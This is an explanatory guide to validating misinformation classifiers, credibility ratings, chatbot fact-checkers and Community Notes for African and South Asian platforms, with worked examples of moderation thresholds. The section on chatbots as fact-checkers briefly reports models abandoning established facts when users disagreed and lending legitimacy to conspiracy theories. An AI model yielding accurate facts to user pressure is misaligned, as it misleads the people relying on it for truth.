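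Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using MBFC because it presents one society's political common sense as fact. Even if one rejects that larger argument, their evidence about MBFC's ownership and scoring justifies not using it as a source of truth in Africa or South Asia. That evidence doesn't discredit all ratings. Angermaier and colleagues cite research showing that NewsGuard's scores are consistent with other raters' scores, and that ordinary people's trust in sources correlates with fact-checkers' assessments. This agreement is reassuring only for the kinds of outlet the studies compared.

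### Fact-checkers' verdicts

Many fact-checkers publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a shared format that software can read. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analysed 214,646 claims in this format, across 51 languages. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. They choose claims that look suspicious, so their archives are a poor sample of what people say.

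As with the hate speech datasets, a classifier's precision on such an archive poorly predicts its precision in a real feed. If a classifier catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, 99% of its flags would be correct on ClaimReview claims with a clear verdict, but only 19% would be correct in a feed where 5% of claims are false.

The shortage of true claims is worse in some languages. The table shows part of the data used in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy* (2024), which tested how well language models verify claims.

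| Language | Claims | Rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 213 | 99 |
| Turkish | 407 | 96 |
| Georgian | 600 | 120 |
| Bengali | 163 | 1 |
| Hindi | 264 | 0 |
| Marathi, Punjabi and Gujarati | 173 | 0 |

A classifier trained on such data could learn that anything in Hindi is false, and it would get a perfect score for Hindi on a test drawn from the same data. That test couldn't measure false positives in Hindi, because it contains no true Hindi claims. Collecting more fact-checks won't help if they are all debunkings. A validator has to add true claims about the same places and topics, such as news reports that a local journalist has confirmed.

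Subject matter can mislead a classifier in a similar way. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) conjectures that news from poorer countries is more often true when it concerns richer ones. For example, an Indian site's report on an American election would be more likely to be true than its report on an Indian one. If that holds in the training data, a classifier may treat a mention of Bihar as a sign of falsehood. The validator can check by replacing "a flood in Ohio" with "a flood in Bihar" in a report and seeing whether the score changes.

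Newer collections are broader but still uneven. *M4FC* (2025), a set of fact-checked images and claims, covers more of the world than the two earlier collections it was compared with. English accounts for 63.8% of its claims, Arabic for 12.4%, Telugu for 3% and Tamil for 1%. It has none in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili or Hausa. Some of the English claims may concern India or Nigeria, so the language figures may understate its geographic coverage, but a classifier trained on these claims would still have few examples of what people there write in other languages.

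These counts show where the examples come from, but they don't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is used in another country. To measure that, a validator could train one copy of a model on 2,000 Indian claims and another on 2,000 Kenyan claims, then test both on new Kenyan claims. The two training sets need to be the same size and have the same share of true claims, or those differences could be mistaken for the effect of the country.

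Software can also search fact-checks for an existing verdict on the claim in a post, so that it doesn't have to judge the claim itself. A verdict from one country can then help in another. In the largest of the three datasets in *MultiClaimNet* (2025), half the groups of matching claims include more than one language. Software could therefore match a Swahili post about a false cure to a French fact-check of it.

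However, there is less data on matching posts to fact-checks in other languages. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) used 55,421 posts for its general multilingual tests but only 7,975 for those in which the post and the fact-check were in different languages. For *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), six Europeans in their twenties judged whether posts and fact-checks matched, in languages including Arabic. Data was also limited for at least one European language, with 118 fact-checked claims in Bulgarian compared with 825 in Arabic. Matching also cannot resolve a new rumour about the county hospital until somebody has checked it with the hospital.

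### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A chatbot with a search engine is the most promising of these tools where fact-checkers are few, because it can look for evidence on a new claim. Its answer depends on what it finds. In an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations in answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to questions about humanitarian crises in ten African countries. UN agencies and other multilateral bodies accounted for 68.8% of the citations, and organisations based in the country concerned for 5.5%.

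Kenya supplied 31 of the 60 local citations. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo came from Congolese sources, and Sudan also had no local citations. Ochiel asked every question in English, which probably put French- and Arabic-speaking countries at a disadvantage, and he did not count how many suitable local sources existed. UN reports may also be more accurate than the alternatives. In a follow-up, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (Whitehead, 2026), 28 of the 33 answers that cited a local organisation also cited a UN body. A chatbot that works this way could confirm a national food shortage, but it could do little to check a claim that only a local radio station had reported.

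UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages on climate science. The best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts when a user disagreed, allAfrica (2026) reported. A fact-checker that does this is of little use in a political dispute. Other failures are harder to score. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

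Whitehead (2026) reports in *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust* that leading chatbots also gave inconsistent answers on politically sensitive African topics. A validator can use such inconsistency to calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which claims are true. Suppose she asks a chatbot twice whether each of 100 claims is true, and it contradicts itself on 30 of them. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are errors. The real rate may be much higher, since a chatbot can also give the same wrong answer twice.

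During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, many people on X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether videos were real. The news agency AFP reported that Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base, and said that footage of a burning building in Nepal probably showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. These examples show why a test should include recycled video, which requires the chatbot to find out where and when the footage was filmed. They don't establish an error rate, and models have improved greatly since.

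There is less evidence about fact-checking in African and South Asian languages. A fact-checking model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, which is much like judging whether one statement follows from another. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did far worse on that second task in African languages than in English. Researchers have begun to build local tools, including a doctoral project described in *NWU PhD Study Extends AI Misinformation Detection Into isiZulu and Sepedi* (Whitehead, 2026). Until a chatbot has been tested in a given language, a validator should assume that its English accuracy is an upper limit.

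### What a text classifier cannot see

Many misleading pictures are genuine, as the Khartoum video was. A caption such as "our airport this morning" becomes false only when someone attaches it to the wrong footage, so a classifier that reads only the caption can't detect the error. *Images and misinformation in political groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) found that around 13% of images shared in Indian political WhatsApp groups before the 2019 election were known misinformation. The study covered only groups that let the researchers in, and its figure excludes any misinformation that fact-checkers had not examined.

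A voice note has to be transcribed before a classifier can assess it, and both steps introduce errors. If software transcribes the crucial words correctly in 80% of Hausa voice notes, and the classifier catches 75% of false claims in correct transcripts, together they will catch about 60% of false claims. A low detection rate could come from transcription errors, so a validator should test the transcription software and the classifier separately.

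WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which prevents the company from running a classifier on their content from its own servers. Fact-checkers can still see some private messages, including voice notes and images, by running tiplines, numbers to which users forward messages they want checked. The resulting sample is biased because people forward what they doubt, and the most harmful rumours may be the ones nobody in the group thinks to question.

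### Media-literacy training and accuracy prompts

Teaching people to recognise falsehoods avoids some of these limits, since they can apply the lessons in private chats. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed participants Facebook's tips for spotting false news and measured discernment, the gap between how accurate participants judged mainstream and false headlines to be.

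The tips raised discernment by 26.5% among about 4,900 Americans and by 17.5% among about 3,300 mostly highly educated Indians recruited online. Several weeks later the gain was still measurable in the US but not in India. The tips had no effect among some 3,700 people interviewed face to face in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. The results differed more between the two Indian samples than between the online Indian sample and the American one. The Indian samples differed in schooling, experience of social media and form of interview, so the study can't show which of these mattered. It would be misleading to conclude that the tips work in India generally.

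Longer training didn't necessarily help. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) tested an hour of in-person training in a study of 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 election. The training did not significantly improve people's ability to identify false stories, and supporters of the governing party became worse at identifying false stories that favoured their side.

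Media literacy can be taught in Bihar. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, describes an experiment there with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages. Students who took a four-month course became better at telling true information from false. The improvement was still there four months later, and their parents improved too. The course was longer than the hour of training that failed, reached people at a younger age, focused on health and had the backing of a state agency. Any of these differences could explain why it succeeded.

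Accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a headline is true before they share it, have the widest evidence. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 34,286 people, including Indians, Nigerians and South Africans. Each person saw about 20 headlines on COVID-19. Both the prompts and brief literacy tips generally improved the quality of what people were willing to share. However, the participants were internet users, like the Indians who benefited from Facebook's tips, and they only stated in a survey what they would share. The study is good evidence that these methods carry over to internet users in many countries, but weak evidence about rural voters or ethnic rumours.

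In the same experiment, averaging ordinary people's ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy in every country. A platform without local site ratings could therefore ask a local panel to rate headlines. The panel would need members from all the main groups, since an average mostly from one ethnic group could reproduce that group's rumours.

### The government as arbiter

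India's government tried to give its own fact-checking legal force. In 2023 it amended its rules for online platforms to provide for a fact-checking unit that, according to Scroll's *Bombay HC strikes down provision in IT rules*, could flag any information about the national government as false. A platform that ignored a flag would lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts.

The government put its Press Information Bureau in charge of the unit on 20 March 2024. The Supreme Court suspended the arrangement the next day, as JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024) reports. Two judges of the Bombay High Court had already disagreed about the rule. According to Bawa's *'Important Issue'* (2026), Justice Patel objected that the rule treated online content differently from print, while Justice Gokhale considered the fear of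 a biased unit unfounded and noted that users faced no penalty.

A third judge sided with Patel in September 2024. He held that the rule was disproportionate and violated the constitutional rights to equality and free expression. He also found "fake, false and misleading" too vague without a definition, according to NE Herald's *Bombay HC strikes down Centre's bid to establish fact-checking unit*. Whether a claim is fake or false can be checked against evidence, but an accurate report that embarrasses a minister can still be called misleading, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag it.

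In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to restore the rule in the meantime. The ruling under appeal removed the penalty for ignoring the government's verdicts, but the bureau still publishes them. A June order of the Delhi High Court (2026) records a petition that relied on one of these verdicts. Officials also have other ways to get posts removed. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes their use of a different section of India's technology law, with little transparency and few means of appeal. A challenge to Sahyog, the government's online portal, is on hold indefinitely, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026).

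Governments have information that fact-checkers need, such as how much insulin a hospital received. A validator can use a ministry's figures as evidence, as long as someone other than the government gives the verdict. If a training set already contains government verdicts, the validator should mark them and check how the classifier performs without them.

### A checklist for validating a credibility score

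1. Find out whose judgement the score imitates: a ratings company, named fact-checkers, a government or a language model. If the vendor won't say, don't use the score to remove or demote anything.
2. List the 200 news sources that local users shared most in the past three months, including Facebook pages and radio stations, and count how many have a rating. Decide what happens to the rest.
3. Ask local journalists, including exiles and people who work in minority languages, to rate 50 of these sources without seeing the imported scores. Where the two differ widely, check whether the outlet lost points for false reporting or for keeping names secret.
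4. Collect 300 true and 300 false claims in each main language, on the same topics and from the same regions. With an error rate of 10%, that gives a margin of about 3 points either way. Report false positives and misses separately, then recalculate precision for the share of false claims in the real feed.
5. Change the place names in some of the claims, and translate others. Scores that change when the facts have not are a reason to reject a text-only classifier.
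6. If the system is a chatbot, ask about each claim several times and in each language, then object to its answer. Record every change of verdict and whether it found a local source.
7. Use a tipline or a panel of volunteers to estimate how much local misinformation travels as images, voice notes and private messages. Publish that share next to the accuracy figures, which don't cover it.
8. Let outlets see their scores and appeal to someone independent of both the vendor and the government. Test again before an election, with new claims.

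## Community Notes and the line of disagreement it learns

A platform can ask its users to decide what is true instead of leaving that to a ratings company, a fact-checker or a ministry. On X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then selects which of these Community Notes appear under the post. The programme began in the United States in 2021, expanded to India in April 2024 and has covered every country where X operates since September 2024.

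At first a note needed only a large enough share of favourable ratings, so supporters of one party could get it approved if enough of them rated it. On 28 February 2022 Twitter, as the company was then called, switched to a bridging rule, which requires approval from people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the switch. Afterwards, contributors split less cleanly into two camps, although the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the rule weakened partisan camps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved the notes. Both findings come from English-language notes, and other changes on the platform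 may have contributed.

### How the formula finds a bridge

The algorithm counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then looks for the values that best predict the ratings people gave:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The general level is the same for every rating, and leniency accounts for people who approve of almost everything. The rater's and the note's positions are points on a line with zero in the middle. The more alike two people rate the same notes, the closer together they end up. The algorithm has no information about anyone's party, religion or ethnicity. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. In the version Bertani and colleagues studied, X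 displayed a note if its helpfulness, the third term, reached 0.40.

Suppose the general level is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater sits at either +1 or −1.

| Ratings of the note | Note's helpfulness | Note's position | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters at both ends find it helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Raters at +1 find it helpful, raters at −1 do not | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
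| Only raters at +1 have rated it, and all find it helpful | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |

The last row is the least obvious, because nobody has objected to the note. Its helpfulness and position must add up to 0.70 to reproduce the ratings, and many pairs of numbers would work. The algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) takes the settings from X's public code, which penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as position. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the position is five times as large as the helpfulness. In effect, the algorithm attributes one-sided approval to shared views until somebody from the other end of the line approves too. X's full system adds further checks, such as a minimum number of ratings.

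### Two rivals at one point on the line

Suppose a note corrects a false report of an election result in a Kenyan county, and 20 Kikuyu and 20 Luo raters all find it helpful. They agree across a major divide in Kenya. But these 40 people have mostly rated English-language notes about American politics, which they judge alike, so the algorithm has put them all at +1. Nobody at −1 has rated the Kenyan note, so, like the note in the last row of the table, it has a helpfulness of 0.12 and X does not display it. If the algorithm had learned its line from Kenyan disputes, with Kikuyu raters at one end and Luo raters at the other, the note's helpfulness would be 0.70.

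The rule can also make the opposite error. If the Kenyan raters all had positions of zero, the product of the positions would also be zero, and the note would get the full 0.70. A note that only Kikuyu raters had seen and liked would get the same score, so the rule would not protect Luo users.

A third error can occur even when the line of disagreement is right. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from March 2026, warns that two large groups may agree mainly in their prejudice against a smaller one. Suppose a note insults a minority whose members make up 10% of the raters at each end. If they all reject it and everyone else approves, its average rating is 0.9 and its helpfulness score is 0.60, well above the threshold. The minority would have to make up more than 30% of the raters to keep the note off the site.

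X has separate models for some regions, countries and languages, and a model for Kenya could learn the line along which Kenyans disagree. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that none of the 149 displayed notes in Greek script got its status from such a model, so a validator cannot assume that a small community has one that works.

### Whether one line is enough

X says it uses a single line because more would risk fitting noise, and that it expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the data already support a second one. They fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, giving each rater and note two positions instead of one. In a separate test on ratings the model had not seen, the typical prediction error fell from 0.377 with no line to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third line barely reduced it further, to 0.289.

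They read the first line as left against right, because notes on immigration and elections divide raters most along it. They read the second as trust in institutions, and notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on it. For example, two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a health agency. A note that both accept has bridged a disagreement that a single left–right line would not show.

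The researchers examined what happens to notes that divide people along the second line. They took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from the middle of the second line. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes in the nearest group and 11.7% of those in the furthest.

That drop does not show that adding a second line would get the missing notes accepted. Their helpfulness was also low in the two-line version, so the present rule would still reject them, and some may be worse notes. X would have to decide whether to require agreement along both lines, which would make the system stricter, or along either one, which would make it looser. The label "trust in institutions" is also an interpretation, and part of the second line may reflect differences between regions or languages.

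Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, give some reason for confidence in the single line that Community Notes learns. They placed X users on their country's main political divide according to which members of parliament they followed. In all 13 countries studied, this placement predicted which side of the line notes about those users' posts fell on. The AUC averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes to elites.

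One formula can probably fit such different countries because Japanese raters, for instance, mostly rate Japanese notes, so American quarrels hardly affect where the formula places them. But Kenyans, Nigerians and many Indians argue about politics in English, and some of the people who rate their notes may also rate American ones. None of the 13 countries compared was in Africa or South Asia. The researchers had also located users in Nigeria and South Africa, but they compared only countries where at least a thousand of the users they had located had written posts that attracted notes.

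Even a line that fits well leaves the most divisive posts without notes. Around the 2024 American presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. In Germany in 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 11.9%. X displayed 39% of notes about scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the missing election notes were accurate, so poor notes may explain some of the gap. Poor notes cannot explain a June 2026 case that DiResta describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Fifty notes tried to correct a rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. The rumour was plainly false, but raters could not agree, and X displayed none of the notes.

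### Reconciling the South Asian figures

According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025), only 1,737 of 1.85 million notes, or 0.094%, were in South Asian languages. South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people and 5% of X's monthly users. Other counts differ, mainly because they cover different notes.

| Source | Notes counted | Total | Displayed |
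|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | South Asian languages, 2025 report | 1,737 | – |
| Bassett | The same archive, July 2025 | 1,608 | 37 (2.3%) |
| Stewart and colleagues | Seven languages spoken in India, September 2024 to June 2025 | 667 | – |
| Trusted Information Alliance | Ten languages spoken in India, to December 2025 | 2,241 | 55 (2.5%) |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | Notes containing Hindi script, with at least five ratings, to June 2026 | 2,540 | About 213 (8.4%) |

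The second count comes from *How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation* by Bassett (2025), the Center's research director. She also gives a share of 0.094%, which fits 1,737 notes but not 1,608. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) has a lower count because it covers only ten months. *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*, from the Trusted Information Alliance, an Indian coalition, gives a share of 0.894% in its text, but its table gives the correct figure, 0.0894%. The sources that count whole languages therefore agree that about one note in a thousand is in a South Asian language.

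The Center's report states that fewer than 40% of South Asian drafts meet X's requirements, compared with about 65% of English ones. BOOM's *X’s Community Notes Rarely Visible In South Asian Languages, Study Finds* wrongly presented these figures as the shares of notes that are visible, and MediaNama gave a similar account. Forty per cent of the 1,737 South Asian notes would be almost 700, but only 37 were visible, and Stewart and colleagues found that X displayed only 7.8% of English notes.

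Bassett's version makes more sense because she applies the 40% only to the bridging test, the second of two tests in her account. Her numbers are at least possible, since the 37 displayed notes would be fewer than 40% of any group larger than 92. The Center also describes the first test as approval from 40% of raters, apparently misreading the 0.40 threshold for a note's helpfulness. The safest figures are the raw counts, 37 of 1,608 and 55 of 2,241.

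Andreou and Sirivianos's much higher rate has two likely causes. They left out notes with fewer than five ratings, few of which could ever be displayed. They also counted any note containing a Hindi character as Hindi, including Marathi and Nepali notes and English notes that quote a Hindi headline. The Trusted Information Alliance found that only 40 of 1,264 Hindi notes were displayed. Six more months of notes would explain some of the difference between 40 and 213, but the larger number probably includes many notes that a Hindi speaker would not call Hindi.

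### Too few raters, or the wrong rule

Bassett blames the low rate mainly on a shortage of people to rate the notes. The Trusted Information Alliance agrees that there are too few raters, and adds that X's rule wrongly treats consensus as truth. The share of notes with the status "needs more ratings" doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is similar for the notes in the Alliance's table (86%) and for English notes (88%), and X gives that status both to a note that three people have seen and to one that 500 people disagree about.

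Andreou and Sirivianos provide better evidence by calculating what each language's publication rate would have been if its notes had received as many ratings as notes worldwide.

| Notes | Typical ratings per note | Displayed | Displayed, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Korean | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| Arabic | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Greek | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
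| Hindi | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |

After the adjustment, only Hindi remained below the global rate. This suggests that a shortage of raters, more than the rule, explains the low rates in small language communities generally. Stewart and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no notes on display.

The explanation is much weaker for Hindi, because Hindi notes already had nearly as many ratings as others, and the adjustment closed only about a third of the gap. The calculation also leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings, where a shortage of raters would matter most. Displaying a note also brings it more ratings, so the number of ratings is partly a result of publication as well as a cause.

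Something else must be holding Hindi notes back, and there are at least three possible explanations. One is subject matter, since the Center found that note-writing in South Asian languages jumps ten- to twentyfold around elections, and election notes do badly in richer countries too. Another is quality, since some drafts were abusive, such as a Hindi note calling Congress party voters "Italian-mafia supporters", which X's system blocked. The third is that the line of disagreement the system learns may not match divisions of religion and caste. During India's 2024 election, BOOM found rival notes supporting and disputing the same posts about Muslims, and false posts whose notes never appeared. Both would happen under any of the three explanations.

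Researchers could separate them by matching Hindi and English notes that cover the same Indian election and have the same number of ratings. Fact-checkers would grade the notes without knowing their status. If good Hindi notes still appeared less often than good English ones, researchers could then fit the formula to Indian raters alone and see whether Hindus and Muslims, or different castes, end up at different points. They should save the data first, because X keeps only its latest release online, and the July 2026 release had about a quarter as many usable ratings as the June one.

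Which explanation is right affects the choice of remedy. The Center suggests temporarily lowering the threshold for languages with few notes. Andreou and Sirivianos oppose this because a coordinated group can most easily take over a small community. The Oversight Board cites research in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. In a community of 200 raters, that is 10 to 40 accounts. Recruiting more raters is slower but safer, and it would help whichever explanation is right, though perhaps not much in Hindi.

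### Meta's change of policy and the Oversight Board's advice

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying fact-checkers to review posts in the United States and would introduce notes instead. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". When a fact-checker rates a post false, Meta shows it to fewer people, but a note leaves its reach unchanged. Notes therefore restrict speech less, but they also do less to stop a dangerous rumour from spreading.

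Meta started from X's public code. In September 2025 it reported that about 6% of its notes were being published and that the programme worked in six languages (English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese). A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board 1* (2025) objected that Meta had published neither its algorithm nor its contributors' ratings. Without them, outsiders cannot check which line of disagreement the algorithm has learned on Facebook, although Meta has told the Board that it plans to release data comparable to X's.

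In November 2025 Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out if it expanded Community Notes abroad. The Board received 23 public comments, none from sub-Saharan Africa, though people from Africa joined its round tables. It neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, and Meta had not asked it to compare Community Notes with fact-checking. It advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and, at least initially, out of countries with repressive governments, a history of organised disinformation or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to wait where it cannot support the local languages and to use "extreme caution" where several divisions drive violence.

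Ethiopia would clearly not get notes under this advice, while India and Kenya would probably fall under the last condition. The Board points to an academic index of democracy for assessing that condition, but concedes that such rankings show more about how polarized a country is than about what divides it. Some experts told the Board that the single line was meant only to find limited areas of agreement, not to capture every division. That is a fair defence of a system that adds context to some posts, but a poor one if the system replaces other protection against false rumours.

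In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta said it would implement the recommendation "in part". It promised to update the Board on its progress and criteria, which may include a method for weighing risks. It did not commit to the six-monthly reports the Board wanted or name any country it would exclude. Outside the United States, Meta has renewed fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less money, according to press reports the Board cites.

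### Fact-checkers and AI as suppliers of notes

Cutting fact-checkers' funding could also affect Community Notes, because some volunteers cite fact-checkers' work. Stewart and colleagues found links to certified fact-checkers in 3.2% of notes. X displayed 12.7% of the notes with these links, compared with 8.1% of the rest. The links did not necessarily cause the difference, since careful writers may be more likely to cite fact-checks. In Italian, notes with these links had no such advantage.

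The share of notes that cite fact-checkers varies by language, from 11.2% in Italian and 8.3% in Indonesian to 1.4% in Arabic. No Urdu note cited a certified fact-checker, and no certified organisation publishes mainly in Urdu. Another 24 languages have only one such organisation each. Most notes do not depend on fact-checkers, but in those 24 languages a single closure could remove the only professional source a volunteer can link to. Only about 27% of certified organisations received no money from Meta, and 8% of fact-checkers expected they might close if Meta ended the partnership.

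AI can make up for a shortage of writers. X began letting AI accounts draft notes in 2025, and the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts in data up to March 2026. People still rate the drafts, so the accounts don't relieve a shortage of raters and could make it worse. If a community supplies 10,000 ratings a month for 500 notes, each note gets 20 on average. Adding 1,500 AI drafts would cut that to five. The Oversight Board also fears that models trained on similar text would crowd out minority views. Meta says it will not accept notes submitted by AI, though people may use AI to help write theirs.

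### What a country should show before relying on notes

A validator should first check whether the line separates the groups whose conflict is dangerous. She can recruit several hundred volunteers from each main community, record their backgrounds confidentially, and have them all rate the same 200 notes on local disputes. If the fitted formula puts Kikuyu and Luo raters at the same point on the line, approval from both will not count as agreement across a divide. The test set should also include notes hostile to a minority that both groups tend to dislike, hidden from ordinary users. The system is not ready if any of these notes reaches the threshold.

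Next she should count active raters in each language and at each end of the line of disagreement. If each note needs 20 ratings, 100 notes a week need 2,000 ratings. Most of X's raters average no more than one a week, so she would need about 2,000 people. By December 2025, only 389 people had ever written a note in Hindi. Where a government punishes critics, Meta or X should also have outside experts try to identify contributors before anyone else does.

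Finally, she should measure how many people see the notes in time. Half of the notes X displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the original post, while half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving every six hours, about five-sixths of all reposts happen before the 15-hour mark. If 10% of false posts get notes, fewer than 2% of all reposts of false posts would carry a correction. She can get local figures by tracking 200 widely shared claims that fact-checkers have found false. Unless the local result is far better, the country needs to keep its fact-checkers.

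## Deciding whether to deploy, and what to watch afterwards

After testing, a validator knows roughly how often a system is wrong in each language. Whether those errors are acceptable depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Deleting a harmless post silences the person who wrote it, while sending it for review takes a moderator a minute or two.

### Choosing an action

The panel that wrote the moderation standard can compare actions by assigning numbers to the harm each one prevents when a flagged post is harmful and the harm it causes when the post is harmless. The table uses invented numbers for posts flagged as inciting violence, and assumes that each harmful post does 10 units of harm if it stays up. The last column gives the result for 100 flagged posts, 40 of them harmful.

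| Action | Harm prevented per harmful post | Harm done per harmless post | Net benefit for 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 10 | 8 | 400 − 480 = −80 |
| Lower in the feed | 6 | 2 | 240 − 120 = 120 |
| Add a label | 2 | 0.5 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Send to a moderator | 8 | 1 | 320 − 100 = 220 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderator spends time on harmful posts too, so that row has a cost of 1 for all 100 posts. The row is also based on the assumptions that moderators always decide correctly and that people see some harmful posts before a moderator reaches them.

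When 40% of flagged posts are harmful, removing them automatically does more harm than good, but the flags are accurate enough for the other actions. Automatic removal is better than doing nothing when more than 44% of flagged posts are harmful, and better than lowering posts in the feed when more than 60% are. If moderators are available, it is the best choice only above 70%, so a platform that dismisses its moderators has a reason to delete more posts automatically, including more harmless ones.

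The numbers depend on the kind of post. For an insult that does only 2 units of harm, removal would have to be right 80% of the time to be better than taking no action. A label may be enough for a misleading statistic, but it would leave someone's home address visible. The numbers are judgements, so the panel should halve and double them to see whether the best action changes. If it does, the milder action is safer.

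### Setting a threshold for each language

Suppose a platform uses a classifier to score 10,000 English posts and 10,000 Swahili posts, with 200 harmful posts in each language. In the invented scores below, the classifier identifies harmful posts with less confidence in Swahili than in English.

| Score | English: harmful | English: harmless | Swahili: harmful | Swahili: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
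| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 9,600 | 70 | 9,550 |

A shared threshold of 0.8 catches 75% of the harmful English posts but only 30% of the Swahili ones. Lowering the Swahili threshold catches more of the harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones.

| | English at 0.8 | Swahili at 0.8 | Swahili at 0.7 | Swahili at 0.6 |
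|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 150 | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| Misses | 50 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| False positives | 50 | 30 | 100 | 250 |
| Precision | 75% | 67% | 50% | 34% |

Moving the Swahili threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 flags 290 more posts, of which 70 are harmful. By the panel's numbers, deleting all 290 would prevent 700 units of harm and cause 1,760. Sending them to moderators would prevent 560 units, with 290 counted against it. The platform should therefore keep the automatic removal threshold at 0.8 in both languages and have moderators read Swahili posts that score between 0.6 and 0.8. In English, only posts between 0.7 and 0.8 are worth a moderator's time.

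This arrangement catches 130 harmful Swahili posts and 170 English ones. If people write 100,000 posts a day in each language and a moderator can read 180 flagged posts in a shift, the platform needs 16 moderators a day for Swahili and four for English.

Separate thresholds for each language are fairer than a single one because they can treat posts that are equally likely to be harmful alike. They do treat users with the same score differently, since a Swahili post that scores 0.65 waits for a moderator and an English one does not. But between 0.6 and 0.7, 17% of the Swahili posts are harmful, compared with only 9% of the English ones.

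That answers only part of the objection, because no threshold makes a weak classifier as good as a strong one. At 0.6, the system flags harmless Swahili posts five times as often as it flags harmless English posts at 0.8. In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) suggest a measure that exposes this trade-off. They divide the lower detection rate by the higher one, do the same for false positive rates, and take the smaller result, so that 1 means perfect equality. The shared threshold scores 0.4. Lowering the Swahili threshold to 0.7 raises the score to 0.5, but lowering it to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.2. Mukherjee and Mathew accept that perfect equality is practically impossible. A platform could also improve its score by making its English moderation worse, so the validator should publish the rates alongside the score.

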